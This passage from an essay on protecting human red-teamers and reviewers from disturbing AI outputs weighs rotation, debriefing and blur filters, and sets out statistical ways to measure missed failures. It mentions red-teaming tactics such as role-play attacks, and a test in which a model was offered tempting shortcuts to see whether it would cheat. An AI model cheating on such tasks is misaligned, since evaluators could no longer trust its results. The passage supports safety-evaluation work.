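People who see a lot of violent or sexual material can start to judge it less severely. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014), Romer and colleagues showed 1,000 American parents six short film scenes, either violent or sexual, in random order. After each scene, parents gave the minimum age at which a child should see the film. The average fell from 16.9 years for the first scene to 13.9 for the last when the scenes were violent, and from 17.2 to 14.0 when they were sexual. Because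 the order was random, the later scenes were not milder on average.

A similar change can happen over several days. *The Effects of Multiple Exposures to Filmed Violence Against Women* (Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod, 1984) reports that men who watched five such films came to react less negatively to them and to see them as less violent and less degrading.

Moderators seem to become desensitised too, and Pendse and colleagues describe this as a natural adaptation to the work. Desensitisation may protect reviewers from distress while making their severity ratings less reliable. A reviewer who gives an output 5 out of 5 on Monday might give a similar one 4 by Friday, so the second output would not count as a severe failure. This is less likely if the scale uses concrete criteria, such as whether an injury is visible, instead of asking how bad the output seems. The film studies mostly measured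 general impressions, so they probably overstate the effect on a reviewer with detailed rules.

Professional judgement can become stricter as well as more lenient. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel found that food-safety inspectors reported fewer violations after more hours of inspecting that day, but more after visiting a place with poor compliance. A run of terrible outputs could therefore make a reviewer stricter for a while.

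Regular discussion of difficult cases can reveal when one reviewer's ratings have drifted from the others'. IWF analysts hold calibration sessions where they share their expertise, according to IWF's *A day in the life of Tamsin, our Hotline Manager*. But if reviewers have all seen the same material, their ratings may drift together, so they still agree. A team can guard against this by agreeing on ratings for a few examples at the start and comparing new outputs with those examples.

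Rest may not reverse habituation, and neither film study tested whether it does. Rotation would at least bring in reviewers who have seen less of the material, but they would also know less about it.

Evidence that exposure limits keep skilled people in the job is thin. The Technology Coalition's *Employee Resilience Guidebook for Handling Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2013), an early industry guide, links secondary trauma (the effects of exposure to other people's trauma) to higher staff turnover and more sick leave. It gives no turnover rates, and nobody seems to have published any for red teams.

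Turnover can also make the work harder for those who stay. Medical Xpress (2021) describes research by Dana Wilson-Kovacs, Brian Rappert and Lauren Redfern on digital forensic examiners in four English police forces. The researchers observed the work for 270 hours and conducted 67 interviews with examiners, officers, managers and others. They reported fatigue from organisational change and frequent staff turnover, and a daily cap on viewing would fix neither of these causes.

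### What rotation costs

Testers need time to learn how to attack a topic. In the South Korean study of university stereotypes, Kim and colleagues found that most participants' first attempts stalled. After getting one harmful reply, they wrote more sophisticated attacks and succeeded more often. "I got the hang of it as I went along," one said. One attack took 26 turns, and most participants thought the 45-minute session was too short. A rule that ended every session after half an hour would have stopped some of them just as they were improving.

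Specialists also learn their topic's rules, slang and typical disguises. The Verge's *Google and YouTube moderators speak out on the work* (2019) describes how YouTube divided its moderators' work into queues for copyright, hate and harassment, pornography and violent extremism. YouTube said this helped them build expertise. It also meant that moderators in the violent extremism queue saw some of the worst material every day.

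A simple example shows how much rotation might reduce findings. Suppose a tester's yield on a new topic rises evenly from 1 to 4 findings an hour over the first 10 hours, then stays at 4. The tester produces 25 findings in the first 10 hours, at an average of 2.5 an hour, and 40 in every 10 hours after that. In the last column of the table, the yield instead falls to 2 an hour after 20 hours on the same topic.

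| How the tester spends 40 hours | Findings if yield stays at 4 an hour | Findings if yield halves after hour 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One topic for 40 hours | 145 | 105 |
| Two topics for 20 hours each | 130 | 130 |
| Four topics for 10 hours each | 100 | 100 |

Staying on one topic produces 45% more findings than rotating through four if the yield doesn't decline. With the decline, it produces only 5% more, and switching topics once, at hour 20, produces more than either. Four short assignments would produce more than one long one only if the yield after hour 20 fell below 1.75 findings an hour, a drop of more than 56%. Whether rotation helps therefore depends on when a tester's yield falls and by how much, which few teams measure.

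These numbers are invented, and the comparison makes two assumptions. The first is that nothing learned on one topic helps with the next. In practice, some lessons will carry over. One of the Korean participants used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing the character from an interviewer to a blind date's best friend, and a similar disguise might work for another harm. If each new topic after the first started at 2.5 findings an hour instead of 1, the four-topic plan would produce about 123 findings. That is more than staying on one topic would produce if the yield halved, but fewer than if the yield didn't decline.

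The second assumption is that all findings are equally useful. A tester who spends 40 hours on one topic leaves the other three untested, and many of the 145 findings may be versions of the same failure. But in a team of four, each person could specialise in a different topic, and every topic would still get 40 hours. If yield did not decline, the team would have 580 findings instead of 400. Rotation is easier to justify when a team is too small to cover every topic at once.

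Daily caps cause a similar hidden loss of findings when the release date is fixed. If a cap halves the tester's time on a topic from 40 hours to 20, findings fall by 55%, from 145 to 65. They fall by more than half because the learning period takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Adding a second tester for 20 hours brings the total back to 130. In this example, the cap reduces findings only slightly if the developer pays for the extra person or allows more days.

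Turnover also reduces findings. Replacing an experienced tester with a beginner would lose 15 findings over the next 10 hours, not counting the time it takes to hire someone. A cap that prevents a few resignations could therefore recover some of the findings it loses.

Evidence from office work suggests that testers should change topics between days or weeks instead of several times a day. In *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (2012), Staats and Gino analysed two and a half years of records from a Japanese bank's loan-processing line. Workers were more productive within a day when they stuck to one task, but across several days those with more varied work did better. This may not apply to testers. Processing loans takes less invention than attacking an AI model and isn't distressing, so the best interval could be quite different.

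A team could track how findings change with time by recording each tester's hours on each topic alongside the findings. The records that Microsoft recommends include the date, prompt and output, but not the time spent. A tester who starts finding fewer failures could be tired, or there could be few left to find. Giving the topic to a rested tester with similar experience would help to distinguish the two. If the new tester finds much more, the topic wasn't exhausted.

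### Keeping the skill while reducing exposure

Good handover notes preserve some of what a tester has learned. Microsoft recommends a shared spreadsheet so that testers can take ideas from one another and avoid repeating work. Besides successful attacks, a useful note would record the replies from attempts that nearly worked, the approaches the tester ruled out and what they planned to try next. It should describe disturbing outputs plainly and briefly, so that the next person doesn't have to open all of them.

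Unfinished work is common in similar jobs. The University of Exeter reports that each forensic examiner in the English study had six to fifteen cases at different stages. Interrupted work can also distract people from their next task. In *Tasks Interrupted* (2018), Leroy and Glomb found that people did better on the next task if they first spent a moment writing down where they had stopped and what they would do when they returned. A tester could write a similar note before an ordinary break.

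The best data on handovers come from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), by Starmer and colleagues, covers nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard format. Medical errors fell by 23%. The researchers compared the periods before and after the training without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. A red team has more time than a hospital ward and less at stake in any one handover, but in both, the person taking over may not know something the previous person knew.

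When people work in pairs, knowledge of a topic doesn't depend on one person. The Technology Coalition recommended that companies with enough work assign at least two people to child abuse investigations, so that there is always a backup. At the Danish hotline, analysts always sit side by side, each at their own computer, and ask each other for help with questions such as a child's age. If one is ill and nobody can step in, the hotline closes for the day. Save the Children believes that working this way provides support and improves the quality of assessments, but it gives no error rates.

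Having two people review everything would probably catch more, although they would share some blind spots and both would see all the disturbing material. The Danish arrangement adds less exposure because the second analyst looks only when the first asks for help, but an analyst who is confidently wrong won't ask.

Teams can also preserve testers' skill by rotating them by severity instead of topic. Two testers who specialise in graphic violence could swap roles each week, with one handling images and video while the other works on text, milder outputs and written reports. Each would see about half as much of the worst material without leaving the topic. The Nottinghamshire police team already sorts material by severity for training, introducing new officers to the least severe legal category first and the most severe last.

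Rotating people between severe and mild outputs works better for reviewing than for testing. An automated grader can sort a review queue by severity, though imperfectly, but a tester can't be sure what an AI model will produce. Reviewers who spend a week on mild outputs may need a few examples to readjust before they rate severe ones again.

Rotation also exposes more people, each to a smaller amount. The Technology Coalition noted that a central team keeps most employees away from the material, while spreading the work across departments brings in more ideas and shared commitment. Which arrangement causes less harm depends on whether the damage builds up steadily or mostly after some threshold, and nobody knows where such a threshold would be.

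### Debriefing and stepping out of role

Testers who spend hours pretending to be an abuser may need more than a break from the screen. Actors use a practice called de-roling to separate themselves from a character, and they debrief by discussing with others how the role made them feel. Pendse and colleagues suggest several versions of de-roling for red teams, such as imagining the malicious user as a separate person or using a different computer profile and chat application for attacks. Some journalists who view traumatic footage mark the start and end of a session by imagining putting on and taking off a protective raincoat.

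The Danish hotline has a more formal routine. At the end of every shift, the two analysts spend 15 minutes each answering set questions about what was difficult, how they reacted and what should happen next. They also have supervision, as therapists do, with at least four individual sessions a year and a compulsory group session every three months. Because the questions are routine, nobody has to decide whether a colleague looks upset enough to ask.

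A red team's debrief could also serve as a handover. Pendse and colleagues propose that testers discuss the strategies they tried and how it felt to succeed with them. Testers from different companies usually can't share vulnerabilities, but their confidentiality agreements may allow them to talk about their feelings.

Nobody seems to have tested whether either practice helps red-teamers. Kim and colleagues offered all their participants a five-minute breathing exercise and held a debriefing, but they took their last psychological measurements after the attacks and before both of these. The study therefore doesn't show whether the exercise or the debriefing made participants feel better.

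*Psychological Debriefing for Preventing Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2002), a review of randomised trials by Rose and colleagues, found no evidence that a single debriefing session soon after a traumatic event prevents PTSD. In one trial, people who had been debriefed were more likely to have PTSD a year later. The sessions reviewed typically asked people to recount one traumatic event, often with a stranger, which is very different from a short daily conversation between colleagues. Still, a red team shouldn't assume that talking about the worst outputs in detail is harmless, and should let people decline to describe them.

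A cooling-off period might work better if people do something absorbing. Holmes and colleagues tested this in *Can Playing the Computer Game "Tetris" Reduce the Build-Up of Flashbacks for Trauma?* (2009). Forty volunteers watched a film with scenes of injury and death, and thirty minutes later, half of them played Tetris for ten minutes. The players had fewer flashbacks over the following week than those who sat quietly. The game may compete with the images for the same mental resources. Forensic Focus includes Tetris among its suggestions for police examiners, but examiners see disturbing images day after day, while the experiment used one short film.

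A half-hour debrief at the end of each four-hour shift also takes up five of every 40 hours. If that time came out of testing, it would mean 20 fewer findings at the peak rate in the worked example, so a team that adopts the Danish routine should add the half-hour to the schedule and pay people for it.

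## Measuring how much detection a limit costs

Suppose a red team starts blurring images in March and finds fewer severe failures in April. The blur may have hidden some, but the model may also have become safer, or the testers may have moved to a harder topic. Ofcom warns that results are hard to compare even between exercises in the same organisation, because each uses its own prompts and attack techniques. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes a similar argument about attack success rates. To measure how much a limit reduces detection, a team has to test reviewers with and without the limit on the same kind of material, or estimate how many failures the team missed.

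### Seeded items

The most direct test is to plant known severe outputs in the review queue and randomly assign each one to be shown with or without the limit. Reviewers know that the queue contains planted items but not which ones they are. The team then compares sensitivity and how often reviewers chose the right severity class under the two conditions. It should also plant harmless items that look suspicious. Reviewers who can't see a blurred image clearly might flag everything, which would keep sensitivity high even if the blur made it harder to tell severe outputs from harmless ones.

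Small losses take many items to detect. The table shows how many items give an 80% chance of detecting the loss with a two-sided test at the 5% level, assuming that reviewers catch 95% of seeded items without the limit.

| Sensitivity with the limit | Seeded items per group | Total viewings |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8,158 | 16,316 |
| 92% | 1,059 | 2,118 |
| 90% | 435 | 870 |
| 83.5% | 113 | 226 |

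A drop in detection from 95% to 83.5%, as in the earlier worked example, would show up after a few hundred viewings, but a drop of one percentage point is practically undetectable. Real trials need somewhat more items than these estimates, which assume independent judgements, because one careless reviewer can affect dozens of judgements.

The obvious objection is that a trial meant to protect reviewers shows them more severe material. In a team of ten, 870 viewings come to 87 each, or about four every working day for a month. A team can reduce this burden in several ways:

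- It can show each item to two reviewers, one with the limit and one without. Suppose both miss 4% of items, only the reviewer with the limit misses another 6%, and only the one without it misses another 1%. About 220 items and 440 viewings are then enough to detect the drop from 95% to 90%.
- It can reuse outputs that people have already labelled, so nobody has to produce and grade new ones. Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks, for example, though these are text and can't test an image filter.
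- It can choose less graphic items whose severity depends on a detail, such as a badge or a real person's face. These test whether a blur hides details, but reviewers may find a blurred wound easier or harder to recognise than a blurred badge.
- It can count seeded items towards the daily cap, so they replace ordinary work.

None of this helps with child sexual abuse material, which a team can't lawfully plant. The gap is serious because blurring can hide how old a person appears to be.

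Seeding can also overstate reviewers' sensitivity, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Keeping 435 seeded items to 1% of the queue would take 43,500 outputs per group, far more than most teams could review. If seeded items make up a larger share, the difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's sensitivity figure, provided the share is the same for both. The seeded items must also be hard enough to detect that a filter could make a difference, unlike those in the Flinders blur experiments.

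Known failures may be easier to spot than new ones, so a red team should be careful about generalising from its seeded items. OpenAI had a similar problem when it planted two services as tempting shortcuts in difficult hacking tasks to see whether its model would cheat. The model attacked neither, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks.

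The test covers both the screening software and the reviewers if the team plants items before automated screening, but only the reviewers if it plants them in the review queue. Neither placement measures whether testers try to elicit a failure or succeed in doing so. To measure that, a developer could train a known weakness into a copy of the model and compare how often testers find it with and without a time limit.

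Teams can also use seeded items to test limits on reviewing hours. One interviewee told Ofcom that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. A team could spread seeded items across the first 20 hours and beyond, then check whether and when sensitivity falls.

### A second review without the limit

A team can look for failures it has already missed instead of planting new ones. It takes a random sample of outputs that reviewers passed as harmless under the limit, or that software never showed them, and has someone examine the originals to estimate how many severe failures went undetected.

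This exposes people to much less disturbing material than seeding does, because most of the sample is harmless. If 1% of the outputs are severe, a sample of 300 contains three on average.

This method is imprecise. If the second reviewer finds no severe failures in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be about 1%, as with the 300 refusals in the earlier example. That would be 50 missed failures in a set of 5,000. The estimate is still imprecise if the second reviewer finds a few. Suppose reviewers found 90 severe failures and passed 5,000 other outputs, and a second review of 300 of those 5,000 finds three severe failures. The best estimate is that the reviewers missed 50, which puts their sensitivity at 64%. But the 95% interval runs from about 10 missed failures to 145, so their sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 90%.

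The second reviewer will miss some failures too. If they catch 80% of them, finding none in 300 outputs rules out only failure rates above about 1.2%. The estimate also includes failures that reviewers would have missed even without the limit. To isolate the limit's effect, the team would have to draw a similar sample from outputs that people reviewed without it.

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much clean results should change the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate. The odds of a 1% rate over a 0.5% rate fall tenfold after 458 clean results, but the odds of a 0.1% rate over a 0.05% rate fall by only 23% after 520.

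The same reasoning shows how a time limit can weaken a clean result. Suppose a skilled tester would break an unsafe model in 90% of attempts and a safe one in 10%. By Kaur's method, one failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. If a cap on hours reduced the tester's success against unsafe models to 60%, a failed attempt would divide the odds by only 2.25. The tester would still report finding nothing, but that result would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

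### Two independent teams

A second team can help estimate how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists count animals with a similar method, capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspection, treating the defects each inspector finds as one catch.

Suppose team A finds 30 severe failures, team B finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures, its 24 imply a total of 60:

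total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two teams found 42 different failures between them (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 remain unfound. The Chapman formula, a common correction for small numbers, gives a total of about 59, with a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 75. The teams could therefore have missed between 0 and 33 failures.

The method assumes that one team finding a failure doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it, and that all failures are about equally easy to find. A limit that applies to both teams breaks the second assumption. If both teams use the same blur and it completely hides 20 further failures, neither team can list them. The estimated total stays at 60 when the true total is 80, and the teams have missed 38 failures instead of the estimated 18. A shared grader or a legal ban has the same effect. More generally, if both teams find the easy failures and miss the hard ones,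 their lists will overlap a lot and the method will underestimate the total.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations in a body of mathematical work with two software searches, one for citations by label and one for citations by name. Since an author normally cites a result in only one of these ways, the lists had little overlap and the estimated total was too high. Two red teams would have the same problem if they divided the topics between them to avoid duplicating work. False alarms also inflate the total. If six of team B's 24 findings were not real failures, the corrected estimate would be 30 × 18 / 12 = 45.

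The estimate also depends on which findings the team counts as matches. Counting 10 matches instead of 12 raises it to 72, and counting 15 lowers it to 48. The team should agree on a matching rule before anyone compares the lists.

Researchers have begun to use the method on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tests it on synthetic, incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and cites related work on security audits by language models.

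The most useful way to test an exposure limit is to have one team work under it and the other without it. In the example, team A found 12 of the 24 failures that team B found, so its estimated coverage is 50%, compared with 40% for team B. If B worked under the limit, the limit might explain the gap, or B might be the weaker team. Switching the limit to team A for a second exercise would help separate the two explanations.

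### Measuring well-being in the same trial

A detection trial can show how much a limit reduces detection, but not whether the limit is worth having. Studying detection and well-being separately can mislead, because people may use the limit differently in each study. A team that measured only accuracy might conclude that blurring images didn't reduce detection, when reviewers had simply uncovered every image. Gillespie and colleagues call for rigorous studies of whether measures to protect well-being work, and a trial that assigns limits at random is a good opportunity for one.

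No single scale captures everything, so a trial needs a few short ones:

| Measure | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distress rating from 0 to 100 | Before and after each session | People may report less distress because they expect the limit to help |
| Diary of intrusive memories | Daily for a week | People forget entries, and keeping the diary may prompt memories |
| CORE-10, on general distress | Every few weeks | Also reflects problems outside work |
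| PCL-5, a 20-item questionnaire on PTSD symptoms | At the start and after a few months | High scores need a clinical interview to confirm them |
| Opt-outs, sick leave and resignations | Throughout | Slow to change, with many other causes |

For these measures, each reviewer needs to keep the same display for days or weeks, because switching between blurred and clear images every minute would make it impossible to tell which caused a bad night. Someone other than the reviewers' manager should collect the answers and give the employer only group results, because reviewers may otherwise hide their distress to protect their jobs.

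Measuring a limit's effect on well-being takes more people than measuring its effect on detection, because the precision of a detection estimate depends mainly on the number of items reviewed. Finding a moderate difference in distress (half a standard deviation) takes about 64 people per group, or about 34 in total if each person works under both conditions. A red team of ten could measure how much a filter reduces detection within a month, but would probably have to pool its results with other teams to learn whether the filter reduces distress. A short trial also can't show whether a limit keeps skilled testers in the job.

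### Setting the largest acceptable loss in advance

A small trial can make almost any limit look harmless. Suppose reviewers catch 190 of 200 seeded items without a filter (95%) and 182 of 200 with it (91%). The difference isn't statistically significant, so a team that likes the filter might report that it had no effect, even though the 95% confidence interval for the change in detection runs from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of nine.

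Medical researchers avoid this mistake with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is no more than slightly worse than the old one. A red team can do the same by setting a margin before the trial, which is the largest loss of sensitivity it will accept, say five percentage points. The filter passes only if the whole interval for the loss lies below that margin. The filter in the example fails because its interval includes a loss of nine points.

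If the filter doesn't reduce detection, about 300 seeded items per group give an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. If it lowers detection by two points, the team needs about 980 per group for the same chance. With a two-point margin, the team would need nearly 1,900 even if the filter didn't reduce detection. Strict margins therefore require much more of the exposure that the limit is meant to prevent.

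The margin depends on a judgement about harm, so it helps to state it as a number of missed failures. A margin of five points means missing five more of every 100 severe failures that reach a reviewer. A developer might accept that for insults but not for fabricated sexual images of real people. Each important harm category needs its own margin and enough items to test it. The team should also limit the combined loss, since a 5% relative loss at each of the five stages would reduce coverage by 23%.

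If the trial shows that a filter reduces distress, the employer may still have good reason to keep it even if it fails the test, and to make up for the lost detection by adding a second reviewer or more time. There is little reason to keep a filter that hides failures without reducing distress. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to choose a margin that suits the result.

### What developers disclose

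Readers of a safety report can take exposure limits into account only if the developer describes them. Ganguli and colleagues set an early example in 2022 by publishing their instructions, warnings, pay rates and well-being survey, hoping to help developers agree on norms.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives less detail in its section on crowd workers. It says that Anthropic works only with platforms that follow its "crowd worker wellness standards", which are in its procurement contracts. The section doesn't specify whether the standards include time caps, filters or a right to refuse topics.

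The card is more specific about testing effort. Two outside companies tested cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated. But exposure limits matter little in cybersecurity because the outputs are rarely upsetting. For long conversations on subjects such as self-harm and violent extremism, a Claude model played the user, and Anthropic's policy experts reviewed transcripts. The account of their review doesn't give the number of transcripts or reviewers.

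Without that information, precise results can be hard to interpret. In long conversations about child safety, the model without a system prompt responded appropriately 84% of the time, with a margin of error of six points. That margin reflects the limited number of conversations and wouldn't normally account for harmful replies that the graders missed.

Anthropic announced newer models in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Their system card also has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

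The GPT-6 Astra card describes attacks written by AI models, simulated users for mental health tests, and difficult requests that came partly from human red-teamers. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. A similar warning about exposure limits would take only a sentence or two.

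Ofcom's 2024 paper gives some older figures. OpenAI had about 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, and Meta used 350 people on Llama 2, including about 20 employees. Google's exercises typically lasted six weeks to three months, but it did not disclose how many people took part. These figures measure effort but not, for example, how many of Meta's 350 people tested for graphic violence or how many declined. Google DeepMind's *STAR* study mentions an opt-out, but not how often people used it. Snap disclosed a limit more clearly. The platform it used with the security company HackerOne automatically blurred harmful images until the tester chose to reveal them.

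Gillespie and colleagues argue that without more disclosure and outside research, it is unclear which harms get too little attention. They work at Microsoft Research but used no internal company information for their essay.

Developers have some reason for secrecy. A list of untested topics might show abusers where to look, and a record of distressed testers could be used in a lawsuit. A developer could address the first concern by naming broad categories in public and giving the details to a regulator. The risk of a lawsuit is a weaker reason, since secrecy then protects the employer and leaves its workers worse off. Ofcom advises developers to share their methods and results as widely as possible, for example in model cards.

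A statement about exposure limits could be short. This one uses invented results:

> Reviewers saw images blurred, could unblur them, and spent at most four hours a day on disturbing material. We did not test for child sexual abuse images, because the law forbids it, or for self-harm videos, because nobody volunteered, so we have no direct evidence about either. Reviewers caught 95% of 435 seeded severe images without the blur and 92% of another 435 with it. The true loss could be as high as six percentage points. We had decided beforehand to accept no more than five, so a second person viewed every sexual or violent image unblurred. Software filtered out 94,820 of 100,000 outputs before reviewers saw them. We checked 300 of these at random and found no severe failures, but about 940 could remain. Our 12 reviewers were about as distressed with the blur as without it, though the group was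 too small for us to rule out a moderate benefit.
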